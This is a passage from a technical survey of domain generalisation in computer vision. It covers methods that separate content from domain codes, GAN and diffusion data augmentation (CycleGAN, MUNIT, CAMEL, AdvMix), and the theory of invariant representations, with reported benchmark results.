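The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows as the distribution of $z_d$ for a particular image moves away from a standard Gaussian, so it penalises every detail that the code stores.

Each training step uses three images, for example the dog photo, a different dog and the house sketch. The decoder is trained to rebuild the dog photo from that photo's $z_d$ twice, once with the photo's own class code and once with the other dog's. It then combines the dog photo's $z_d$ with the house sketch's class code. No target exists for this image, so a discriminator given the label "house" judges whether it could be a real picture of a house. Image-to-image translation models use similar swaps to change an image's domain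 while keeping its object.

These steps catch both failures in the table. If $z_d$ held everything, the swap would return the dog photo, and the discriminator would reject it because it isn't a house. If the class code held everything, rebuilding with the other dog's class code would return the other dog, and the pixel error would be large. The steps don't penalise a milder leak, in which the class code contains style information that the decoder ignores. A label classifier that reads the code could still rely on that information.

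Mathieu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the class from each code, using cartoon game characters, toys (the NORB dataset) and faces. From the domain code $z_d$, its test error was 59.8%, 79.9% and 96.4% respectively, against 60.7%, 80.0% and 96.4% for guessing, so almost no class information had leaked into $z_d$. From the class code, the errors were 5.2%, 13.5% and 0.08%. They ran no comparable test of how much pose or lighting information the class code kept. Without the discriminator, the model failed to separate the two codes. They describe this failure inconsistently, warning in the method section that the decoder could ignore the class code but reporting in the experiments section that it ignored $z_d$.

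### When one code holds everything

The effect of a failed separation depends on which code holds the whole image. If it is $z_d$, swapping codes between images fails, but a classifier that uses only $z_c$ may still work well. If it is $z_c$, the classifier receives every domain factor, much as in ERM, so the second code doesn't help.

One remedy is to make a code too small for the whole image. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, worked with pairs of images that share one factor, such as two views of the same car. The decoder rebuilds the first view from that view's viewpoint code and the other view's car code. If the viewpoint code is large, it can simply carry the first image, car included. If it is small, the decoder has to take the car from the other code. They found that reconstruction alone can fail when the codes are too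 large. The right size is hard to choose, however, because it depends on how complex the unknown factors are. They therefore added a discriminator that compares real pairs of views with pairs in which the second view combines the first view's car code with a viewpoint code from an unrelated image. (They also proved that this kind of data cannot guarantee that the same viewpoint gets the same code for every car, which is a question of identifiability.)

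Noise is another remedy. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, apply dropout to the content code before the decoder receives it, which sets random entries to zero. The label classifier still reads the clean code. Since $z_c$ is now an unreliable source for rebuilding the image, the decoder does better when the encoder puts lawn, lighting and line thickness in $z_d$. Without the noise, they point out, $z_c$ could hold everything and $z_d$ nothing. The full objective is

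$$\alpha L_{\text{pred}}\big(y, w(z_c)\big) + \beta L_{\text{dec}}\big(x, g(\psi(z_c), z_d)\big) + \gamma L_{\text{dis}}$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $\psi$ is the dropout. For $L_{\text{dis}}$, two small networks try to predict each code from the other, and the encoder learns to make them fail. Jaiswal and colleagues used $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the label loss has a thousand times the weight of the reconstruction loss. With too much weight on reconstruction, they note, information needed for the label would also move into $z_d$.

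The method uses no domain labels. Its main test used MNIST digits rotated by 0°, ±22.5° and ±45° in training and by larger angles at test. The table compares the full model with an ordinary network, with a version that keeps the noise and decoder but lacks the two adversaries, and with the method of Xie and colleagues, which does receive the angle:

| | Ordinary network | Noise and decoder only | Full model | Xie and colleagues |
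|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at training angles | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy at ±55° | 82.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy at ±65° | 67.4% | 68.2% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| Training angle predicted from $z_c$ (chance 20%) | 58.6% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 38.4% |

In this experiment, removing more information about rotation did not reliably improve accuracy at unseen angles. The noise and decoder removed much of this information but barely changed accuracy, while the adversaries removed less of it and improved accuracy more. The method of Xie and colleagues also removed a great deal, but it was no more accurate than the ordinary network at ±55° and less accurate at ±65°. The full model's advantage also extended to stroke thickness, which never varied in training. On heavily thickened strokes, it reached 60.6% accuracy, against 53.4% for the ordinary network and 51.9% for the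 method of Xie and colleagues.

On the face photographs that Xie and colleagues used, the full model identified the person with 95% accuracy, while lighting could be predicted with only 24% accuracy (chance was 20%). On Amazon reviews, the model beat DANN on all twelve pairs of product categories.

However, without domain labels, this method is limited in what it can separate. The losses sort information by whether it helps to predict the label, and spuriously correlated features help during training. On Coloured MNIST, colour would therefore go into the content code along with shape. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that the method is not designed to produce fair predictions from biased data.

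*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) is a more recent attempt to stop a code from going unused. It trains on two reconstructions, one from the shared code alone and one from both codes, and adds an adversarial penalty. The first reconstruction ensures that the shared code carries information.

### Mutual information and a third code

Mutual information measures every kind of dependence between two codes, and it is zero only if they are independent. A penalty on it would therefore catch the squared coordinate that the difference loss misses. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Learning with Disentangled Representations*, estimate it with a network $T$:

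$$\hat{I}(z_c; z_d) = \max_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}\big[T(z_c, z_d)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(z_c, z_d)}\big]$$

A matching pair combines the dog photo's content code with the same photo's domain code, while a shuffled pair combines it with the house sketch's domain code. If the codes are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and the estimate is zero. If $z_d$ also records that the image shows a dog, $T$ can give matching pairs a higher score, and the encoder learns to remove this dependence. The estimate shares a weakness with the domain classifier. With a limited network $T$, it is only a lower bound, so a value near zero may mean that $T$ is too weak.

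Their model, DADA, has three codes instead of two. The third, a class-irrelevant code, is for things like the lawn behind a dog, which is neither part of the dog nor a domain factor such as drawing style. A domain adversary has little reason to remove the lawn if lawns occur in several domains. DADA first trains a classifier to predict the label from the codes. The encoder is then trained to make the classifier's prediction from the class-irrelevant code as uncertain as possible. This works for backgrounds that are unrelated to the class. If most lawns appear with dogs, however, a lawn predicts "dog", and the same loss removes it from the class-irrelevant code.

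DADA addresses an adaptation problem with one labelled domain and several unlabelled test domains mixed together. On five digit datasets, Peng and colleagues added its parts one at a time and averaged accuracy over the five choices of labelled domain:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.5% |
| DANN | 49.6% |
| DADA, class-irrelevant code only | 54.9% |
| + domain adversary | 57.5% |
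| + normalised feature lengths | 60.4% |
| + reconstruction | 62.3% |

Normalising the lengths of the feature vectors, which has nothing to do with separation, improved accuracy slightly more than the domain adversary did. The results table has no row that isolates the effect of the mutual-information penalty. The gains were also smaller on harder data. On DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles, a ResNet-101 reached 20.1% accuracy without adaptation and 21.5% with DADA.

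Recent work still puts an adversary on each code. *Learning Domain- and Class-Disentangled Prototypes for Domain-Generalized EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) treats each person as a domain and splits recordings of brain activity into a class code and a domain code. A domain classifier is applied to the class code and a class classifier to the domain code, both with reversed gradients.

### Separation as a constraint

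Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, use neither domain labels nor a domain adversary. Their method, DDG, minimises the label loss subject to a constraint on the decoder. For any two training images $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, it requires

$$\big\lVert x - g\big(z_c(x), z_d(\tilde{x})\big)\big\rVert_1 \le \gamma$$

If the average violation is positive, training raises the weight on the constraint, so nobody has to set that weight by hand.

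With the dog photo as $x$ and the house sketch as $\tilde{x}$, the decoder must return an image close to the dog photo even though it receives the sketch's domain code. In the table of swaps, this happens when the content code holds everything. With $\gamma = 0$, the constraint could hold only if the content code determined the whole image and the decoder ignored $z_d$. The margin $\gamma$ leaves room for separation, but nothing in the formula directs domain factors into $z_d$. DDG can add a GAN discriminator applied to swapped images and a loss that requires two successive swaps to restore the original. These make the images sharper, and the swapped images can serve as additional training data.

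With a ResNet-50, DDG reached an average accuracy of 88.9% on PACS, compared with 87.2% for ERM. When sketches were the test domain, DDG scored 84.3% and ERM 80.4%. Training on swapped images raised the PACS average to 89.3%. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five medical centres, DDG scored 96.6% and ERM 95.6%. On VLCS, DDG scored 80.0%, compared with 77.8% for ERM and 80.2% for class-conditional DANN.

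Zhang and colleagues chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out images from the test domain, so that domain was not truly unseen. How models are selected can affect accuracy as much as the method does. ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 87.2% on PACS in their experiments, but 85.5% in another 2021 paper that selected models using only the training domains. This 1.7-point difference is as large as DDG's lead over ERM.

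### Keeping or discarding the domain code

Most two-code models discard the domain code at test time. DSN and the model of Jaiswal and colleagues predict from the content code alone, as does *DIVA* (2019), a variational model that needs both class and domain labels in training. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* that this discards useful information. Suppose a model must tell dogs from fish in photos and sketches. The photos have backgrounds, such as a house or the ocean, but the sketches do not. An invariant code must therefore drop the background, even though it would help the model classify a blurry photo from a new domain.

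They support this with a theorem. If the photos $X^1$ carry $\varepsilon_1 > 0$ of information about the label $Y$ that the sketches lack, then the best invariant code $Z_I$ satisfies

$$I(X^1; Y) = I(Z_I; Y) + \varepsilon_1$$

where $I$ is mutual information. This is a statement about predicting labels in a training domain. It does not show that the additional information stays correct elsewhere, and an appendix to the paper concedes the point. In one of their own datasets, giving the digit 1 the background that had accompanied the digit 2 in training cut accuracy on the digit 1 by 40%. Bui and colleagues reply that such reversals are unlikely in the real world, where camels do tend to stand in deserts. The dispute comes down to how often test domains break the associations in the training data, which varies from one application to another.

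Their method, mDSDI, has no decoder. A domain adversary acts on $z_c$, an ordinary domain classifier trains $z_d$ to reveal the domain, and the label classifier reads both codes. A penalty pushes the covariance between the codes toward zero. To make $z_d$ useful on new domains, a meta-learning step holds out one training domain at a time. It takes a trial gradient step on the other domains, then measures the label loss on the held-out domain and updates $z_d$'s encoder and the label classifier to reduce that loss.

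Like DSN's difference loss, the covariance penalty detects only linear overlap. It also penalises the correlation that label shift creates between content and domain. Houses are much more common among the PACS photos than among the sketches, so in a batch with equal numbers of photos and sketches, a perfect indicator of "house" and a perfect indicator of "photo" have a covariance of about 0.037. The penalty would therefore push even ideal codes to change. It also needs a lot of memory, and training a ResNet-50 with it on PACS took around 30 GB on the GPU. An adversarial alternative avoided the large covariance matrix but gave more variable results. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) makes a related criticism of the overhead of running separate encoders for style and content.

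Bui and colleagues selected models on the training domains, which makes their results more relevant to unseen domains than DDG's. These are their PACS accuracies with a ResNet-50:

| Model | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| Content code only | 84.5% | 77.4% | 98.0% | 74.7% | 83.7% |
| Domain code only | 85.2% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% |
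| Both, no covariance penalty | 86.4% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Both, no meta-learning | 84.4% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.7% | 84.4% |
| Full mDSDI | 87.7% | 80.4% | 98.1% | 78.4% | 86.2% |

The full model beat ERM on paintings and photos, which have informative backgrounds, and fell slightly behind it on cartoons and sketches, which mostly lack them. This fits the argument for keeping the domain code. But separation without meta-learning scored below ERM, so separation alone cannot account for the improvement. The domain code alone also reached 72.5% on sketches, where colour and background don't help. It must have learned a good deal about object shapes, because the label loss trains it too.

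Across seven datasets, mDSDI averaged 67.9%, against 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL. Bui and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which each digit class keeps a background colour that it had in training. On this dataset, mDSDI reached 89.7%, compared with 65.7% for the content code alone. But on Coloured MNIST, another synthetic dataset, where the correlation between colour and label reverses at test, mDSDI scored 10.1%. Using the content code alone might not have helped, since DANN and ERM both scored 10.0%.

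Some newer methods based on CLIP keep both content and domain information. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) learns one set of visual prompts (trainable inputs to the image encoder) for domain-invariant features and another for domain-specific ones. It uses the domain-specific encoder to build prototypes, or reference vectors. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* adds separate class and domain heads to CLIP and trains the domain head on written descriptions of image style. A further loss keeps the two heads' outputs apart.

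## GANs that change an image's domain and keep its object

Separating content from domain also makes it possible to create new training images. A GAN can turn a photograph of a dog into a painting of the same dog, which a researcher can label "dog" and add to the training set. An ordinary classifier then learns from pixels rather than from the content code. If the training set shows the same dogs in many styles, style no longer helps to predict the label. This is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images. Most augmentation uses hand-written changes such as cropping or rotation, but here a GAN learns the change from data.

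### CycleGAN

Matched pairs, such as a photo and a painting of the same dog in the same pose, hardly exist, so a translator has to learn from two unpaired collections. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN for this purpose. It trains two generators. $G$ turns images from domain $X$, say photos, into images that look like domain $Y$, say paintings, and $F$ translates in the other direction. Each domain also has a discriminator. The adversarial loss for $G$ is the usual GAN loss, except that the generator receives a photo $x$ instead of random noise and the discriminator compares $G(x)$ with real paintings $y$. This loss compares whole collections. A photo of a dog could become a painting of a house as long as the translated photos, taken together, had the distribution of real paintings. Zhu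 and colleagues therefore add a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the generators when a round trip fails to return the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1\big]$$

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and the cycle loss, which has a weight of 10.

The cycle loss improves CycleGAN's translation of street photos into maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. With the adversarial loss alone, the network produced the same map for every photo, yet it still got 53% of pixels right, presumably because street scenes resemble one another. With both losses it got 58% right, and the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, rose from 0.07 to 0.16.

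### What cycle consistency keeps fixed

The cycle loss forces a translated image to keep enough information to rebuild the original, but it does not force the object to stay the same. Suppose $G$ turned every photographed dog into a painted horse and every photographed horse into a painted dog, and $F$ reversed the swap. The cycle loss would be zero, and if dogs and horses were equally common in both domains, the discriminators could not detect the swap. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar error when CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings in street scenes.

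The generator can also change an image's colours. CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photos of sunsets, because these satisfied the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses equally well. Zhu and colleagues fixed this with an identity loss, $\lVert G(y) - y \rVert_1$, which trains $G$ to leave an image unchanged if it already belongs to the output domain.

In practice, the network's architecture often preserves the object. CycleGAN changed colour and texture well but barely altered its input when trained to turn dogs into cats. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their generators are better suited to changing appearance than geometry. This limitation is useful for augmentation, where the object's shape should stay the same.

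When class proportions differ between domains (label shift), no architecture lets a translator both match the target domain's distribution and keep the object in every image. Houses are much rarer among the sketches in PACS than among the photos, so a translator whose output matched the sketches perfectly would have to turn about 88% of the house photos into sketches of something else. Translating within one class at a time avoids this but requires labels in both domains.

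### MUNIT and DRIT

CycleGAN gives one output per image, although a photo could become many different paintings. In *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) prove that strict cycle consistency makes any translator deterministic. Their model, MUNIT, produces varied outputs by splitting each image into a content code $c$, which the domains share, and a style code $s$, which is specific to one domain. To translate a photo into a painting, MUNIT encodes the photo's content, draws a random painting style from a standard Gaussian and decodes the two together.

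As in CycleGAN, discriminators judge the translated images. MUNIT also trains each encoder and decoder to be inverses of each other. It rebuilds each image from its own codes, and it re-encodes each translated image to recover the codes that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert E_2^c(G_2(c_1, s_2)) - c_1\rVert_1\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert E_2^s(G_2(c_1, s_2)) - s_2\rVert_1\big]$$

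Here $E_2^c$ and $E_2^s$ are the content and style encoders for paintings, and $G_2$ is the painting decoder. The first loss keeps the photo's content in the painting, and the second prevents the decoder from ignoring the random style. The resulting cycle consistency is weaker than CycleGAN's, because translating back restores the photo only if the photo decoder receives the photo's original style code.

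Much of the separation between the content and style codes comes from the network's layers. The content encoder normalises the mean and variance of each feature channel, which removes much of the information about colour and texture. The decoder then rescales each channel with a new mean and variance computed from the style code. Huang and colleagues accordingly define content as the underlying spatial structure and style as its rendering. MUNIT trains without class labels, so its content code holds what determines the label only if the label depends on structure. Huang and colleagues also prove that at the optimum the content codes have the same distribution in both domains. This marginal invariance conflicts with label shift, just as DANN's objective does.

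*Diverse Image-to-Image Translation via Disentangled Representations* (Lee, Tseng and colleagues, 2018) introduces DRIT, which adds a domain classifier that acts on the content codes, as in domain-adversarial training. DRIT also swaps the style codes of a photo and a painting, then swaps them again and requires the model to recover both original images. On a task that turns outlines of shoes into photos, removing the domain classifier raised the error in rebuilding the correct photo from 0.135 to 0.208.

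Lee and colleagues also translated labelled MNIST digits into the style of MNIST-M and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. Its accuracy on MNIST-M was 74.5% with CycleGAN's translations, 86.9% with one DRIT translation per digit, and 91.5% with five. DANN reached 77.4% and DSN 83.2%. On a second task, from rendered objects to real photos of them, DANN and DSN did better, with 99.9% and 100% against DRIT's 98.1%. Both tasks are domain adaptation, since the translator trained on unlabelled images from the test domain.

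### Model Patching

*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) used CycleGAN to counter spurious correlations in data where every group appears in training. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, the label is "landbird" or "waterbird" and the domain factor is the background. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network learns to use the background and is less accurate on waterbirds over land.

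Their method, CAMEL, has two stages. First, it trains a CycleGAN for each class that translates between that class's groups, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Because both collections contain only waterbirds, the translation is unlikely to turn one into a landbird. Second, CAMEL trains a classifier on the images, giving most weight to the worst-performing group in each class. A consistency loss penalises predictions that change when the background changes:

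$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\Vert\,\tilde{m}\big)$$

$\tilde{x}_z$ is the version of image $x$ translated into group $z$, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $\tilde{m}$ is the average prediction over these versions. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. GDRO minimises the loss of the worst group without generating images.

| Dataset | Label | Domain factor | ERM | GDRO | CAMEL |
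|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Correlation | Even or odd digit | Zigzag lines | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| CelebA-Undersampled | Blonde or not | Gender | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| ISIC | Benign or malignant lesion | Coloured bandage | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

On the MNIST task, Goel and colleagues also ran a class-conditional domain adversary, which reached only 72.9%. They explain that translation imposes a stronger condition because CAMEL compares two versions of the same seven, whereas the adversary compares the clean sevens with the zigzag sevens as two distributions. If the prediction stays the same for every digit, it also has the same distribution in both groups, but the reverse does not hold. Their estimate of the information that predictions carry about the group was 0.69 for the adversary, 0.67 for ERM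 and 0.02 for CAMEL.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the GAN. On Waterbirds, when Goel and colleagues replaced CycleGAN with ordinary augmentations such as rotations, flips and masked patches and changed nothing else, the best accuracy on the worst group was 88.5%, against 89.1% with CycleGAN. Using both gave 90.6%. CycleGAN did narrow the largest gap between groups, from 6.5 to 3.1 points. On ISIC, the skin-cancer data, the method and ERM both scored 92.5% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. That measure favours ERM, however, because only benign images contain bandages, so using bandages as a shortcut improves its ranking.

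CAMEL needs group labels and examples of each group it translates into, so these results concern known domains. They are consistent with the large comparison by Wiles and colleagues, in which CycleGAN augmentation performed best under spurious correlation.

### Model-Based Domain Generalization

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, applied a similar idea to unseen domains. They assume that one function $G(x, e)$ turns an underlying image $x$ into its appearance in any domain $e$, and that this never affects the label. For hospital scans, $G$ would change the stain and lighting but not the cells. Their method minimises the ordinary label loss on condition that predictions stay the same under the domain change:

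$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x) = f(G(x, e)) \;\text{ for every domain } e$$

If the condition holds, the classifier has the same error in every domain, so minimising the error in one domain also minimises the worst case. $G$ is unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues train MUNIT on the training domains and use it to generate a restyled copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image. They also relax the condition to allow an average distance of up to a margin $\gamma$ between $f(x)$ and $f(\tilde{x})$. Training raises the weight on this distance in the loss while the distance exceeds $\gamma$ and lowers the weight when the distance falls below $\gamma$.

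Requiring a classifier to keep its prediction when the translator changes an image's domain can exclude features that marginal invariance allows, such as colour in Coloured MNIST. A classifier that relies on colour would change its prediction if the translator turned a red seven green. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that Coloured MNIST violates the assumptions behind the proof, because its colours depend on the label, but their method still beat earlier ones on it.

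Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier domain-generalisation methods on benchmarks that include Coloured MNIST, PACS, Camelyon17 and FMoW, a collection of satellite images. This is the best case, so typical gains were smaller. Their tuning was stricter than in many papers from that time. According to Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, they selected models by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation on PACS and Coloured MNIST and used separate validation domains for Camelyon17 and FMoW.

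The proof concerns the true $G$ on all domains, including unseen ones, but MUNIT learns only from the training domains. Robey and colleagues concede that we cannot expect the learned model to cover all the variation in unseen domains.

### AdvMix

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, combined the two meanings of "adversarial". Their method, AdvMix, uses a GAN to change an image's style and a worst-case search to choose the new style. The GAN is StyleGAN, which builds an image from coarse to fine resolution with a separate style input at each level. In faces, the coarse inputs control features such as pose, and the fine inputs mainly control the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine inputs $z_\perp$ have no bearing on the label, while the coarse inputs $z_\parallel$ may. For each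 training image, AdvMix finds inputs that reproduce it, then searches for the fine inputs that raise the classifier's loss most:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{z}_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde{z}_\perp)), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is StyleGAN's decoder and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters.

AdvMix's search helps when the generator rarely produces some styles. One test used a linear classifier and red, green and blue digits, but 99.9% of the digits used to train StyleGAN were red. Choosing colours at random gave 53.6% accuracy, because green and blue seldom came up, while AdvMix gave 85.0%. With a balanced generator, random choice did better than AdvMix, at 88.6% against 85.1%.

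On the CelebA face photos, AdvMix raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 90.2% to 92.3%, cutting the error by 21%, while random restyling reached only 90.4%. The test used the ordinary CelebA test images, so the improvement is within one collection. The assumption that changing the fine inputs preserves the label is reasonable for smiles, but for hair colour, which Goel and colleagues used as a label, changing the colour scheme could make the label wrong.

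### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split image generation into separate networks for the object's shape, its texture and the background. A fixed formula combines their outputs:

$$x = m \odot t + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where $m$ is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the texture and $b$ the background. Each network receives a class label. During the generator's training the labels agree. Afterwards, Sauer and Geiger draw them independently, which produces images such as a pirate ship with the texture of a banana, and train classifiers to name the shape.

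They tested this on variants of MNIST in which colour or texture predicts the digit in training but is random at test. Their Coloured MNIST has ten classes, unlike the two-class version above. The table shows test accuracy; guessing would give 10%. IRM looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every training domain, and LNTL trains features to carry no information about colour.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
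|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two domains | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Real and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

In the control (second row), extra GAN images that preserve the link between texture and digit hardly help, so the gain comes from breaking that link. IRM did much better on the textured digits (76.8%) when it had five training domains.

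On ImageNet the benefit was smaller. Sauer and Geiger measured how much a classifier's accuracy drops when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own. Training on their generated images reduced the drop from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but most of that reduction came from a 2.8-point fall in accuracy on matching backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9% to 80.1%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

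The method relies on strong prior knowledge. Sauer and Geiger specify in advance which factors exist and how they combine, and for ImageNet they start from a pretrained GAN and a pretrained object detector. They note that the division into object and background fails for complex scenes and many medical images.

### Missing domains and artefacts

A GAN translator can produce only the styles it was trained on. If sketches are the held-out domain in PACS, a translator trained on the other three styles can turn each dog image into a photo, a painting or a cartoon for training the classifier, but not into a sketch. As with a domain adversary, accuracy on sketches then depends on whether the learned invariance extends to a new style. Unusual images can also cause errors within a known domain. CycleGAN's horse-to-zebra translation failed on a picture of a man riding a horse because its training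 images contained no riders.

Generated images may also contain artefacts, such as blur or odd textures. If a researcher translated only dogs into cartoons, the artefacts would create a new spurious correlation with the label "dog". CAMEL reduces this risk by comparing translated images with one another, since they all contain similar artefacts. Another loss keeps the prediction for the real image close to the average prediction for its translated versions. Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining dependence on backgrounds to the difference between generated and real images.

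### Diffusion models since 2025

Newer work increasingly replaces GANs with text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that these models can generate or translate images without any samples from the test domain. *IELDG* (2025), which also covers semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), describes several such methods, including one that uses varied prompts to create an artificial test domain. Researchers also fine-tune CLIP on images generated by diffusion models.

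*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) measured the effect on DomainNet with 20 training photos per class. Each prompt included a class and a domain, such as clipart or painting. Accuracy rose on photos and on the other domains, but only a little on quickdraw, a domain of very simple line drawings. These domains are not strictly unseen, because the prompts included the test styles and the diffusion model has very probably trained on web images in most of them.

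Diffusion images also have artefacts. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) trained an object detector on clear daytime images together with generated fog and rain. This did not significantly improve accuracy in real fog and rain, and sometimes reduced it. The generated images looked realistic, but their features clustered too tightly to represent real bad weather, and a detector could learn flaws such as physically impossible changes in fog density. Another drawback is that diffusion augmentation typically makes a dataset 10 to 30 times larger, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues report in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025). In their experiments within a single domain, augmenting only the examples that a network is slow to learn worked better than augmenting everything.

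Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, compared a GAN with a diffusion model on rare classes instead of new domains. They cut eight of 37 cat and dog breeds to 20 or 50 training photos each, then added 500 generated images per breed. Accuracy on the rare breeds was 81.0% without generated images, 77.8% with images from FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, and 82.7% with images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. Over three runs, the GAN's harm was statistically significant and the diffusion model's benefit was not. For the breeds with 20 photos, the GAN's images formed tight clusters away from the real ones, a sign that it had collapsed to a few similar outputs. Stable Diffusion did better partly because of pretraining, since it had already learned from a vast collection of captioned images, whereas FastGAN learned each breed from at most 50 photos.

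## What theory guarantees about invariant representations

The methods described so far assume that if a representation looks the same in every domain, a classifier that works on it in one domain should also work in another. The usual justification is a bound on test error, and most later theory concerns a term in that bound that no one can measure without test labels.

### The bound behind domain-adversarial training

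Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound that Ganin and colleagues later used to justify DANN. For a labelled training domain $S$ and a test domain $T$ with only unlabelled data, every classifier $h$ in a family of two-class classifiers satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on the two domains and $\lambda$ is again the joint error of the best single classifier in the family. The exact definition of the divergence is

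$$d(S,T) = 2\,\max_{h,\,h'}\;\Big|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

so it is large if some pair of classifiers mostly agrees on one domain and mostly disagrees on the other.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. On the test domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, they disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often there than on the training domain. On the training domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

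Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a divergence of this kind from unlabelled data. The method is to label every training image 0 and every test image 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and compute the divergence from its error $\epsilon$. DANN's domain classifier does this, and Ganin and colleagues take their distance $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$ from this result. DANN's objective includes the training error and the divergence but not $\lambda$, so DANN relies on $\lambda$ being small. Ben-David and colleagues state that if no single classifier does well on both domains, low training error is no reason to expect low test error.

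Even when $\lambda$ is small, the bound gives no useful number for a neural network. With finite samples it gains the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

for $m$ unlabelled images per domain, a failure probability $\delta$ and a family with VC dimension $v$, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For $v = 100$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this term alone is 1.78, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. As Sicilia and colleagues note, the VC dimension of a neural network is large enough to dominate such bounds. The theorem is therefore a reason to try DANN, and it cannot certify a particular model.

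### A perfect alignment that ruins the classifier

The bound applies to fixed inputs, but an encoder changes the inputs that the classifier receives. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of what can go wrong. The training inputs are uniform on $(-1, 0)$ and have label 1 above $-\tfrac12$. The test inputs are uniform on $(1, 2)$ and have label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A classifier that outputs 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and 0 elsewhere is perfect on both domains.

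Now suppose that an encoder adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both domains become uniform on $(0, 1)$, so no domain classifier can beat chance. But the training points now have label 1 above $\tfrac12$, while the test points have label 1 below it. Whatever a classifier outputs for a given value, it is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so for every classifier

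$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1$$

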